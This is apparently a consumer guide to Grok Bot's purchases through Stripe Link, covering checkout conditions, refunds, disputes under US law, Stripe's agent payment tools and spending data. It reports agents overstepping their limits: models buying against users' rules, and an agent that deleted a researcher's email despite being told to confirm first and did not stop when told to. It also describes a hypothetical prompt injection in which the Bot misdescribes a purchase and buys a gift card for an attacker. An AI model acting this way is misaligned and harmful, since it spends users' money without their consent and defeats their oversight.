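| Men's US size and width | The Bot chooses a UK or women's size 9 |
| Named website and seller | The Bot goes to a fake shop, or buys from an unknown seller on a real one |
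| Maximum total with all costs | Tax, fees or fast shipping make the order too expensive |
| Delivery date | The Bot saves money with slow shipping or places a pre-order |
| Right to return the shoes | The Bot accepts a discount on a final sale |
| Nothing else in the order | The order includes a warranty, a subscription or another Bot's socks |
| No substitutes | The Bot replaces a sold-out size or model without asking |
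| Stop at the final checkout page | The user discovers a mistake only after the payment |
| No second order without asking | A missing confirmation leads to two pairs |

The price limit has the strongest evidence behind it. When a product cost 20% more than the shopper's stated maximum, the models tested by Shimizu and colleagues bought it only 0.4% of the time. Below the maximum, price had little effect on their choices unless the instruction was cautious. A generous limit can therefore lead to a worse deal, so it is better to set the limit just above the expected total. In this example, a limit of $140.00 leaves $1.80 above the expected $138.20.

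Naming the seller and requiring that the item be returnable also address weaknesses the models showed in that experiment. Some models bought from a new, unrated seller at least 93% of the time. The models held back from 92% of final-sale clothing purchases under the cautious instruction but only 17% under the permissive one.

Specific conditions work better than a general request to be careful or unbiased. Allouah and colleagues found that telling agents to ignore a product's position on the page had little effect, while telling them to put price first made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" label.

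The drawback is that the user gets more questions. With the most cautious wording, the models often held back from purchases that people would have allowed. The extra questions are a minor inconvenience for a $138.20 pair of shoes that has to fit, but they may be annoying for a weekly order of the same toothpaste. For routine orders, the user could keep the conditions on product, seller and price but remove the instruction to stop at the final checkout page, since Link will still ask the user to approve the payment.

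The Bot can also ignore an instruction. Shimizu and colleagues gave each model a short list of one person's buying rules. Every model did better with the rules, but still bought in 11% to 48% of the cases where that person wouldn't have allowed it, depending on the model. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting email from the researcher's real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when told to.

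An "Ask first" rule for purchases gives Grok Bot a second reason to stop. Even if the Bot ignores the instruction, Link withholds the card until the user approves. If the Bot skips the agreed stop and the spend request arrives early, the user should deny it and check the cart.

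## Refunds, disputes and ending the Bot's access

Because the shop charges the single-use card and Link charges the user, the user can recover money in two ways. The shop can refund the single-use card, and Link then passes the money on to the user. Or the user can dispute Link's charge, either with Link or with their own bank.

### How a refund reaches the user

Shops normally send a refund to the card number that paid. A single-use number can't buy anything by then, but Link can still receive money through it. A refund for the $131.00 shoe order would go through these steps:

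1. The shop issues the refund and gives the user a confirmation.
2. The money goes to the single-use number.
3. Link returns it to the underlying payment method.
4. The user's bank adds it to the account, which may take several business days.

A refund should appear in the user's Link Activity and then on their card or bank statement. If it is missing from either, Link asks the user to contact support with the date, amount and reference number from the shop's confirmation. An agent can also check the refund, because Stripe records its amount, status and creation time with the original spend request.

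The single-use card's number can confuse shop staff because it doesn't match any of the user's physical cards. If staff ask for the last four digits, they need those of the single-use card. A shop that asks to see the original card for an in-store return may need the order confirmation instead.

The user gets back only what the shop refunds. If the shop keeps the $11.00 shipping charge and deducts a $12.00 restocking fee, the user gets $108.00 back.

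If Link shows a pending amount but the shop has neither an order nor a payment, the user can ask the shop to confirm this and send the confirmation to Link Support.

### When Link itself gives refunds

Link wants users to try the shop first. If that fails, Link may refund a purchase when:

- Link charged the user more than once for it.
- The user believes the charge is unauthorised or fraudulent.
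- The charge came after the user disconnected the agent.
- The charge went through without the user's biometric approval.

The user has 120 days from the completed transaction to ask Link for reimbursement, and Link pays up to the purchase price or $500, whichever is lower. To apply, the user signs in to Link and chooses "Contact Support", then "Help with a completed purchase". Link aims to reply within five business days.

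Under the policy, Link won't review complaints that the agent chose a different product, shop or option than the user intended, which is probably the mistake people worry about most. It refers those complaints to the agent's platform, which for Grok Bot is SpaceXSI. Under Stripe's October terms, the user is responsible for the agent's purchases unless a transaction results from Stripe's own technical failure or error.

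Link also refuses to review a transaction that the user has already disputed with their bank, so it makes sense to ask Link first. The user should not wait too long, however, because the deadline for disputing the charge with the bank can come sooner than Link's. Suppose a purchase is completed on 7 December 2026 and appears on a credit card statement sent on 20 December. Under federal law, the card issuer must receive a billing-error notice by 18 February 2027, while Link's deadline is 6 April.

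### Link's purchase protection

Link also offers free insurance on some purchases. Stripe's *Link Purchase Protections* (2026), in effect since 8 September, limits it to US residents and to eligible goods from eligible merchants. The insurance agency Cover Genius handles claims, and Stripe doesn't have to pay if the insurer refuses.

Link's *What’s covered with protections?* lists the maximum amounts. The exclusions below are examples, and the insurers' full terms contain more:

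| Protection | Maximum per claim | Available for Grok Bot purchases? | Examples of exclusions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Damage, loss and theft | $500 | Possibly | Food, gift cards, tickets, motor vehicles, goods for resale |
| No-fee returns | $250 | Possibly | Jewellery, used or refurbished goods, personalised items, plants |
| Price protection | $500 | Possibly | Set by the insurer's terms |
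| Refund guarantee | $1,000 | No, listed only for Meta's Muse | Damaged or faulty items, shipping charges, taxes |

Running shoes aren't among the exclusions listed in Link's *What’s not covered for damage, loss, and theft protection?*, *What’s not covered for return fee protection?* or *What’s not covered for refund guarantee protection?*.

Neither Stripe's terms nor Link's list mentions Grok Bot. Stripe doesn't exclude agents in general, since it has separate terms for Muse, but a single-use card works at many shops that may not be eligible merchants. The user can find out after each purchase. Link sends a confirmation email when a purchase qualifies, and the details also appear under Activity, according to Link's *How do I know if my purchase is protected?*

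The length of cover depends on the protection. Link's price protection, which normally refunds the difference when an item gets cheaper, lasts 90 days from purchase or delivery. The Paypers' *Stripe launches Link wallet for autonomous AI agent payments* also describes 90 days of protection at selected merchants. If the user deletes their Link account, cover ends at once, except for claims they have already started.

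This insurance may have to replace the protection the user would otherwise get from their own credit card. Under Stripe's terms, the user doesn't get the underlying card's benefits or rewards when Link creates a separate payment method for a purchase. A user who relies on a card's extended warranty should pay with that card directly.

### Rights under US law

US law gives people rights that don't depend on Link's policies. Regulation Z covers credit cards, and Regulation E covers debit cards and electronic payments from bank accounts. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau publishes both rules with official interpretations.

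| | Credit card | Debit card or bank account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most the user owes if a thief uses a lost or stolen card | $50 | $50 if the user tells the bank within two business days of learning of the loss, and up to $500 after that |
| If the thief has only the card number | Nothing | Nothing, if the user reports it within 60 days of the bank sending the statement |
| Undelivered goods | The user can dispute the charge as a billing error | No equivalent federal right, though the card network's rules may help |
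| Deadline for reporting an error | 60 days after the issuer sends the first statement showing it | 60 days after the bank sends the first statement showing it |

If a user waits more than 60 days to report an unauthorised withdrawal from a debit card or bank account, they may be liable, with no $500 limit, for any later unauthorised withdrawals that an earlier report would have prevented.

Under Regulation Z, a *billing error* can be fraud, a wrong amount, a missing credit, or goods that the user didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. The user has to send the issuer a written notice, and the issuer must resolve the complaint within two billing cycles and no later than 90 days. Meanwhile, the user can withhold the disputed amount.

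Link complicates this because the credit card pays Link, not the shop. Under the official interpretation of Regulation Z, when a consumer pays through an intermediary, the billing-error right covers the goods rather than the payment service if the card funds the purchase at the time the consumer makes it and for the same amount. A normal Link purchase seems to meet both conditions. If it does, Link could not defeat a dispute over the goods just by arguing that it delivered the payment service it sold.

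Under Regulation Z, the user also has a separate right to raise complaints about a purchase, including poor quality, against the card issuer. The user must first try to resolve the problem with the seller. The purchase must normally cost more than $50 and take place in the user's home state or within 100 miles of their address. It may be unclear where an online purchase took place.

Stripe's terms add protection for US debit cards and bank accounts. Stripe promises to cover the full amount of any Link purchase that the account's owner neither authorised nor benefited from, as long as the owner reports it within 60 days of it appearing in their transaction history. The October terms exclude purchases made by an agent the owner has connected, but they can't remove the owner's rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the law behind Regulation E, because the act bars agreements that waive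 them.

### Why an approved charge is hard to call unauthorised

Under both regulations, a payment is unauthorised only if someone other than the user made it without authority and the user didn't benefit. A user who connected Grok Bot, asked for shoes, approved $131.00 with Face ID and received a pair will struggle to argue that the payment meets any of these conditions.

A payment may still count as authorised even if the Bot went beyond the user's instructions. Under the official interpretation of Regulation E, someone who gives their debit card to a relative or colleague is fully liable if that person spends more than the owner allowed, unless the owner had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. A bank could argue that the same rule applies when a Bot buys the wrong shoes.

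Stripe's terms support the bank's argument. Under the terms, a user who connects an agent authorizes its transactions, including ones that differ from the user's instructions. The terms also describe the agent as an "electronic agent" under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that most states have adopted. Under that law, software can form a binding contract even if nobody reviews what it does.

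The answer is less certain when the Bot misdescribed the purchase. Suppose a prompt injection makes it request $131.00 for running shoes while it buys a gift card for an attacker. The user approved the amount but not the gift card, and got nothing from the purchase. Under Regulation E's interpretation, a payment is also unauthorised when a thief obtained the card or login through fraud.

The bank could reply that nobody stole the user's card or login. The user approved a payment to Link, and their own agent spent it. Neither regulation was written with AI agents in mind, and the comparison with a relative who borrows a card doesn't settle what happens when an outsider manipulates the borrower. The user's case is strongest if an attacker received the goods, and weakest if the Bot simply made a mistake and the user kept the shoes.

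Shopify announced on 25 November that it now gives merchants more evidence for contesting chargebacks on orders placed by agents, according to PYMNTS's *Shopify Gives Merchants Proof to Fight Agentic Order Chargebacks* (2026). Link can presumably show a bank when and how the user approved the spend request.

### Musk's promise to compensate users

On 15 October 2026, Musk said that SpaceX would fully compensate users for losses from a purchase mistake or a card leak. That would fill the largest gap in Link's policy, since Link doesn't refund purchases when the agent chose the wrong product.

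But SpaceXSI's page on approvals and payment details, where users would most expect to find the promise, doesn't mention compensation, even though it was updated more than five weeks later. The page gives no claim form, deadline or maximum amount, and Stripe's terms don't commit SpaceX to paying anything. It is also unclear whether a "mistake" includes a poor choice as well as a clear error, or whether SpaceX would pay for return shipping.

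A user who loses money should still ask SpaceXSI for compensation and cite Musk's statement, but approving a risky purchase because of the statement would be unwise.

### Three problems with the $131.00 order

#### The shoes never arrive

The user should contact the shop first. Under a Federal Trade Commission rule, an online seller must ship within the time it promised, or within 30 days if it didn't specify one. If it can't, it has to let the customer choose between waiting and cancelling for a full refund.

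If the shop doesn't reply within 48 hours, the user can return to Link for a review of the case, according to Link's FAQ. But Link's refund policy doesn't list non-delivery as grounds for a refund, so Link may send the user back to the shop. With a credit card, the user can then send the issuer a billing-error notice. With a debit card, the user can ask the bank for a chargeback under the card network's rules.

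#### The Bot bought the wrong model

Acting quickly matters most, because the shop may be able to cancel the order before it ships. Once it ships, the user depends on the shop's return policy, because federal law gives no general right to return an online purchase just because the buyer chose badly.

The user should compare the order confirmation with what arrived. If the shop sent a different model from the one the Bot ordered, a credit card user can dispute the charge because the goods weren't delivered as agreed. A bank dispute will probably fail if the Bot ordered the wrong model, since the shop sent what was ordered. A misleading listing may also give the user a claim against the shop.

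If the Bot makes a mistake, the user should report it to SpaceXSI and ask the company to cover any return costs. Link's no-fee returns may help if the purchase qualifies.

#### A stranger used the card number

The user should contact Link Support immediately and disconnect Grok Bot. Disconnecting it also makes any unused cards expire. They shouldn't approve another request for the shoes until Link explains the first charge.

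The user has the best case for a refund when a stranger has used the card number. Link's grounds for a refund include unauthorised charges, and Stripe's exclusion for agent purchases shouldn't apply, because the stranger made the purchase, not the Bot. Stripe might disagree if the Bot gave the number away, for instance after a prompt injection.

If Link refuses, the user can go to their bank. The bank will see a payment to Link that the user approved, so the user needs to show that someone else spent the money. An order sent to an unfamiliar name and address would be good evidence. If the bank accepts the evidence, a credit card user should owe nothing, as should a debit card user who reported the charge in time.

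### Which records to keep

Link doesn't have the shop's order details, and the Bot may have given the shop a different email address from the one on the Link account. The user should therefore check the Bot's inbox as well as their own, and save:

- the approved spend request, including the Bot's explanation
- the product page and the final checkout page
- the shop's order confirmation and return policy
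- the chat in which the user asked for the purchase
- messages to and from the shop, with dates
- any refund confirmation
- the last four digits of the single-use card, but not the full number

Link's transaction history also logs what the agent did, but the shop's confirmation is better evidence of what the Bot ordered. It is best to save these records before deleting a Bot or clearing its files.

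### Ending the Bot's access

Disconnecting Link stops new single-use cards, but the Bot may have other ways to pay. To remove them all:

1. In the Link app, open Connected Apps, select Grok Bot and tap "Disconnect". Its open spend requests and unused cards then expire.
2. In Grok Bot, go to Settings → Vault and remove saved payment cards. Disconnect Shop Pay and X Money if they are there.
3. Pause or delete any routine that could shop.
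4. On the Bot's computer, delete cards saved in shop accounts and sign out of the shops.
5. Delete files containing receipts, addresses or card details from the computer's /workspace folder, after saving anything needed for a refund.

SpaceXSI's list starts with the routines, which is sensible when a project has ended. After a suspected card leak, the user should start with Link, because that cancels the cards.

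Deleting the Bot is no substitute for these steps, because its files and browser sessions stay on the shared computer.

Disconnecting the Bot may not stop payments the user has already approved, such as subscriptions. Link may refund charges made after the user disconnects the Bot, and a screenshot showing when that happened would help with a claim.

The user's bank accounts also stay connected to Link. Stripe tells users to contact the agent's platform if they want to delete data the agent has already received. Someone who also wants to delete their Link account should wait until all refunds have arrived and they no longer need the purchase protection.

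## Stripe's payment tools for AI agents and how much they are used

Link's single-use card is meant for shops that haven't prepared for AI agents. Stripe also makes tools for shops that have, and for businesses that want to issue their own cards to agents. The tool determines how much of the checkout form the agent has to fill in, who identifies the shop to Link, and where a thief could spend a stolen credential.

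### Issuing for agents and Link Agent Wallet

Stripe Issuing lets a company create payment cards and set rules for them. In April 2026 Stripe launched Issuing for agents, a version for AI agents. Hill explained in the launch post that Stripe built Link's wallet on it. Issuing for agents is for businesses, while Link is for consumers.

A business that uses Issuing for agents decides how its users sign up, where it keeps their money, what each card may buy and when an agent can move funds. It can also run its own fraud check whenever a merchant asks for authorization. Hill's examples include developers whose agents handle recurring purchases, expense services that check an agent's spending as it happens, and marketplaces that give sellers cards so their agents can pay suppliers.

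With Link, Stripe has already made most of these decisions. SpaceXSI could have built its own card for Grok Bot on Issuing for agents, but it would have had to design the approval process, collect money from users' banks and handle refunds, all of which Link does for it. Users can also manage several agents in Link, so someone who connects both Grok Bot and another assistant can see what each one spends.

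### How an agent chooses a credential

Link can give an agent three kinds of credential, depending on how the shop takes payment:

| How the shop takes payment | Credential | What the agent does with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An ordinary card form | Single-use card | Enters the card details in the form |
| A supported Stripe checkout with Link switched on | Link Pay Token | Puts the token in a field made for agents |
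| A programming interface that accepts Shared Payment Tokens | Shared Payment Token | Sends the token to the interface |

A programming interface, or API, lets one program place an order with another without using a web page. Few ordinary shops offer agents an API, so Link uses single-use cards by default.

The agent has to inspect the checkout before it sends a spend request, because the request includes the type of credential. Stripe lets an agent correct some details later, but not the type, so an agent that picks the wrong one will probably have to send a new request and have the user approve the same purchase again.

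### Buying a $35.00 book in three ways

Stripe's developer guide uses the example of buying *Working in Public*, a $35.00 book from Stripe's own publisher, Stripe Press, with a single-use card. The other two versions of the example below assume the shop also supports the tokens.

#### With a single-use card

The agent names the shop in its spend request. After the user approves $35.00, the agent collects the card and enters its details, along with the billing and delivery addresses, into the checkout form.

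This works at the most shops but also leaves the most room for error. The agent could put the apartment number in the wrong box or miss the menu for selecting a state.

#### With a Link Pay Token

Some Stripe checkouts contain a block of code for AI agents that people can't see. The purchase then goes through these steps:

1. The agent opens the checkout page and looks for the block, which is often inside a smaller Stripe page embedded in the shop's own.
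2. It checks that the block has a field for a Link Pay Token and reads the ID of the shop's Stripe account. If either is missing, it asks for a single-use card instead.
3. It sends Link a spend request for $35.00 with the account ID but without a shop name or web address. Link works out who the seller is.
4. The user approves the request, and the agent collects the token.
5. The agent inserts the whole token into the field at once instead of typing it character by character.
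6. The card form disappears, and a single saved card with the user's email address takes its place. The agent submits the payment.

The token also supplies the billing and delivery addresses, so the agent has far less to fill in. It lasts at most 30 minutes, while the single-use card in Stripe's example lasts twelve hours.

An agent can use Stripe's hidden block safely without obeying other hidden text on the page. It needs only two facts from the block, whether the field exists and which account to pay, and the user still has to approve the purchase. This limit matters because a hidden block that tells agents what to do looks a lot like prompt injection, and an agent that obeys any hidden text would be easy to trick.

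#### With a Shared Payment Token

If Stripe Press sold the book through an API, the agent wouldn't need a checkout page. It would get the seller's network ID, which Link uses to recognise the seller, and include it in the spend request. After the user approved $35.00, the agent would send the Shared Payment Token to the API with the order. Stripe Press would use the token to create a payment on Stripe and would never receive a card number.

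A seller can accept the token directly or through the Machine Payments Protocol, a set of rules for programs that charge other programs. The protocol suits purchases that no person would make at a checkout, such as an agent paying for a single use of an online service. Link's command-line tool can decode the seller's payment request to find the network ID.

A Shared Payment Token also works with only one seller, as Stripe explains in its refrigerator example, so a thief who stole the token for the $35.00 book couldn't spend it at an electronics shop. Stripe hasn't shown that Link restricts a single-use card to the shop in the spend request. A Link Pay Token probably does work at only one shop, since the agent has to supply the shop's account ID to get one.

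### What shops can do for agents

Stripe sells shops tools that let AI agents read prices and stock directly. An agent that does this is less likely to make mistakes than one that has to interpret a web page.

Stripe and OpenAI developed the *Agentic Commerce Protocol*, a standard format in which a shop describes its products to an agent and the two build an order. A shop that implements the protocol itself has to publish a product feed, run a checkout that agents can use and keep up with changes to the standard. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Suite* does this for the shop, which only has to upload its catalogue or connect it to Stripe.

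In Stripe's refrigerator example, the fictional grocer GreenMart sends its catalogue to the suite, and the household's shopping agent puts together an order. The agent receives the following checkout as structured data:

| Item | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Two cartons of organic milk at $4.49 | $8.98 |
| Two boxes of free-range eggs at $4.87 | $9.74 |
| Saturday delivery, 9:00 to 11:00 | $4.99 |
| Tax | $0.13 |
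| Total | $23.84 |

The data also includes a later delivery slot, 11:00 to 13:00, for $2.99, so an agent can easily see that waiting two hours saves $2.00. An agent reading a web page might miss that option in a menu.

GreenMart remains the seller. It sets the prices, delivers the groceries and has to check that the milk is in stock before it accepts the order. If GreenMart uses Stripe to process payments, Link can handle the Shared Payment Token so the agent doesn't have to. Otherwise, Link can issue a single-use card.

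Stripe also supports a competing standard, the Universal Commerce Protocol. Stripe used it to enable checkout in Google's AI Mode and Gemini, according to EMARKETER's *Stripe releases hundreds of features at Stripe Sessions*. Google joined partners that already included Facebook and Microsoft, Payments Dive reported. Stripe plans to handle changes to the protocols, so a shop that uses the suite has less reason to worry about which standard wins.

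Stripe uses *WebMCP* for agents that shop in a browser. WebMCP lets a web page offer actions that an agent can call directly, so the agent doesn't have to work out from the page which button does what. *How Stripe is designing Checkout for AI agents* (Mecozzi and Kaliski, 2026) describes how Stripe used WebMCP to make agents' browser purchases faster. Stripe now recommends WebMCP to developers together with Link Pay Tokens.

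This approach suits agents like Grok Bot better than the Agentic Commerce Protocol does, because these agents already work in a browser. It also leaves the shop's normal checkout in place for human customers.

### Which credentials does Grok Bot use?

The public information on Grok Bot mentions only one Link credential, the single-use card. Stripe names Grok Bot among the agents that use Link but doesn't describe the credentials Grok Bot receives.

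Grok Bot may also use Link Pay Tokens, though SpaceXSI has not announced that it does. The Bot's browser can open the checkouts that accept them, and Stripe advises every developer to use them there. A user can tell which method the Bot used by watching its screen at a Stripe checkout. The card form changes to show one saved card with the user's email address if the Bot uses a token, whereas the Bot types in a card number if it uses a card.

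Grok Bot is less likely to use Shared Payment Tokens for ordinary shopping, since they require a seller with a suitable API. The Bot could in principle order through an API from its computer's terminal, but SpaceXSI doesn't describe such purchases.

Until SpaceXSI says more, users should assume that the Bot pays by card everywhere.

### How Grok Bot compares with Muse

Meta's assistant Muse is the best-documented consumer agent on Link. At the more than one million businesses that accept Link, Muse can check out instantly with a payment method the user has saved. Stripe's announcement doesn't name the credential used for these purchases, but the description fits a Link Pay Token. At other businesses, Muse gets a single-use card.

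| | Grok Bot | Muse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where Link payments are available | United States and, apparently, Canada | United States |
| Payment at shops that accept Link | Single-use card, and possibly a token | Instant checkout with a saved payment method |
| Payment at other shops | Single-use card | Single-use card |
| Where the user approves the amount | Probably on Link's website or in its app | In the chat |
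| Cost of the agent | Part of a paid subscription | Free |
| Link's refund guarantee | No | Yes, on eligible purchases |

Approving a purchase in the chat is quicker, and the user can look back at the conversation that led to it. But with Muse, Meta's software displays the total and collects the user's answer. If Grok Bot uses Link's approval screen, the user sees the amount in an app the Bot doesn't control. That gives some extra protection against a faulty or compromised agent, although the agent still writes the explanation on the screen.

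Meta and SpaceXSI also make money differently. Meta hopes that transaction fees from purchases will help pay for running Muse, according to Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*. SpaceXSI charges a subscription, so it earns money even from a Bot that never buys anything. Meta therefore has a stronger reason to make buying easy, though that doesn't show that Muse recommends worse products.

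Other agents use Link for narrower purposes. Konrad lists the general assistant Instinct, the work agents Skydive and Town, and newer apps such as Underdog. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic also used Link, but not yet for purchases by their agents. Link's figures on agent shopping therefore don't include some of the most widely used AI assistants.

### What Stripe and the agent makers gain

A company that connects a new assistant to Link doesn't have to persuade each user to type in a card, because hundreds of millions of people already have one saved there. The company also avoids storing card numbers, which would make it a more attractive target for thieves.

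Stripe benefits if agents bring more sales to the shops whose payments it already processes. When Stripe announced the wallet, its president, Will Gaybrick, presented it as a source of growth for businesses. The single-use card also gives Stripe a role in purchases at shops that use another payment company, where it might otherwise have none.

The tools are also useful outside ordinary shopping. In Stripe's example, an agent watches for a free table at a popular restaurant and pays a deposit when one appears. A person would have to keep checking the website and might lose the table while looking for a card.

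Agents create work for Stripe too. Konrad reports that Hill's team has a Slack channel for each agent on Link and discusses problems and requests in daily meetings. Stripe also has to deal with fraud and refund claims on purchases that a user approved but an agent made.

### Why the card networks are uneasy

Yang writes in *Stripe’s AI Shopping Lead Puts Card Giants on Edge* that Stripe's lead in agent payments has put the card giants "on edge". Yet Link's single-use cards can run on Visa's or Mastercard's network, so a shop that charges one is still taking a card payment.

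The card networks probably worry about who controls the customer. With a Link card, Link stands between the user's bank and the shop, so the user may lose their own card's rewards and takes some complaints to Link instead of the bank. Banks and networks spend heavily on rewards and complaint handling to keep people using their cards.

Link can also influence which payment method the user chooses. The wallet holds bank accounts as well as cards, and Hill wrote in April that support for *stablecoins* was coming. These are digital currencies that keep a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. At a shop that accepts Stripe's tokens, a purchase funded from a bank account might not need a card network. Single-use cards still use the card networks for now, but they also help Link win users whom it could later move to other ways of paying.

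Visa and Mastercard have their own schemes for agents, Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay, both from April 2025. The agent gets a token in place of the user's card number. The payment still comes from the user's card account, so the bank remains directly involved and the user should keep the card's usual benefits.

Link and the networks' tokens could work together. In the launch post, Hill also promised support for "agentic tokens". If Link adds them, users could still approve purchases in Link but pay the shop with their bank's own card.

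### How fast agent spending has grown

Konrad's article put the number of agents on Link at about 70 in September and 200 in October. Spending rose faster. By mid-November, it was about 80 times its 1 September level, and over the Black Friday weekend it reached 115 times that level, according to figures Stripe released on 8 December and FinWave Japan's Japanese-language article *Stripe's AI agent purchases over Black Friday reach 115 times the 1 September level* (2026).

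Stripe's chief economist, Ernie Tedeschi, had posted earlier figures on 28 November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Had Their Biggest Shopping Day Ever on Black Friday*, reported them, including a comparison with the previous record two days before Black Friday. Together, the two releases give these increases:

| Day | Spending | Number of purchases | Compared with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black Friday, 27 November | Up 95% | Up 71% | The previous Friday |
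| Black Friday, 27 November | Up 36% | Up 32% | Wednesday, 25 November |
| Cyber Monday, 30 November | Up 65% | Up 55% | The previous Monday |

The number of people using agents on Black Friday rose by 49% from the previous Friday. The average user made about 15% more purchases, and the average purchase was about 14% larger. New and returning users contributed more to the increase in spending than larger purchases did.

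The long-term growth looks especially large because it is measured from 1 September, when Grok Bot had offered Link payments for only four days and Meta hadn't released Muse. Much of the 115-fold increase may come from new agents joining Link, but the published figures don't separate this from increased use of the older ones.

The starting amount was also small. Stripe describes the peak as an annual rate of more than $1 billion, or about $2.7 million a day. Dividing that by 115 gives roughly $24,000 for 1 September. The amount may have been higher, because Stripe gave only a minimum for the peak, but it was probably still in the tens of thousands of dollars. At October's average purchase of $235, $24,000 would be about a hundred purchases that day across all agents on Link.

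### How much people spent

Growth rates alone don't show how common agent shopping is. Agents placed $20 million in orders through Link from Black Friday to Cyber Monday, according to the New York Times, as cited by Landymore. At the $248 average purchase Stripe reports for most of that period, this would be about 80,000 purchases.

Stripe processed $40 billion in total payments over the same shopping period in 2025. The agents' $20 million in 2026 equals 0.05% of that. If Stripe's total grew in 2026, the agents' share that year was smaller.

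The annual rate of $1 billion can also be misleading because it is based on spending during the busiest shopping days of the year, extended to twelve months. By the same method, the $20 million over four days would come to about $1.8 billion a year, but people buy less after Christmas.

Bain consultants estimate that agents account for about 0.4% of online purchases worldwide and 0.2% of their value, Faisal reports. These shares are several times larger than Link's 0.05%, but they cover a broader market. Stripe's analysis includes only Link purchases that the user told an agent to complete, so it leaves out people who ask a chatbot for advice and then buy the product themselves.

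The same definition excludes anything Grok Bot buys with a card saved in Vault or with Shop Pay, so even an exact count of its Link payments would miss some of its purchases.

### What agents bought

Travel, including flights and hotels, was the largest category of agent spending in the first half of November, at more than 40%, possibly because people were planning holiday trips. Retail's share rose to 63% on Black Friday and was 52% on Cyber Monday. In the seven days to 30 November, retail made up 51% of spending, travel 33%, everyday errands 5% and events 3%.

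Travel accounts for a large share even though single-use cards work badly at hotels that take a deposit first and the balance later. The figures don't show how many bookings had this problem, or whether the agents paid with cards or tokens.

Within retail, furniture, electronics and appliances together accounted for 29.8% of spending in the week to Cyber Monday. Clothing, shoes and jewellery made up 15.4%. Electronics drove much of the holiday growth, and people spent more on each purchase than they had in October:

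| Category | Average purchase in October | Average on 27–29 November | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All purchases | $235 | $248 | 6% |
| Retail | $157 | $203 | 29% |
| Electronics | $268 | $359 | 34% |

The overall average rose much less than the retail average because retail purchases, which are smaller than average, made up a larger share of all purchases over the holiday weekend.

The largest retail purchases cost more than $10,000, so the $500 limit per request that Stripe published in May can't still apply to every user and agent, although it may apply to some Grok Bot accounts. Link caps refunds at $500, which would cover only a small part of a $10,000 purchase.

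### Do people come back?

Among people who used an agent to buy something during the Black Friday period, 41% were doing so for the first time. Stripe found that 56% of people who made one purchase with an agent went on to make a second, and 78% of those who had made nine made a tenth.

Someone who has already bought nine things through an agent is probably keener than the average first-time user, and the people who disliked the experience have dropped out by then, so the rising percentages don't prove that each purchase makes people like agents more. The 56% is more informative because it includes everyone who tried an agent. It may still rise, since people who first used one in late November have had little time to return.

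Many people aren't ready to let AI agents buy things for them. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) cites survey figures showing that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task and 23% trust it to handle transactions. In *What Link data tells us about AI spending*, Hill reports that half of 394 surveyed Link customers used AI for shopping research at least monthly. That post's spending figures, such as a rise from $183 to $359 a month among the heaviest spenders, cover what people pay for AI products rather than what agents buy.

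Brian Stempeck, whose company Evertune tracks how AI models portray brands, called the holiday growth "definitely disappointing". Tedeschi replied that the technology was only three months old and still "a pretty small slice" of Stripe's business, but that its users seemed to be coming back. Both views fit the data, since spending through Link grew very quickly between September and November, but nearly all online shopping still took place without an agent.

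None of these figures is for Grok Bot alone. Its share of the $20 million could be much larger or much smaller than the average of $100,000 across 200 agents, because the list includes both Meta's heavily promoted assistant and small specialist apps. Neither Stripe nor SpaceXSI has published how many users have connected Link to Grok Bot.
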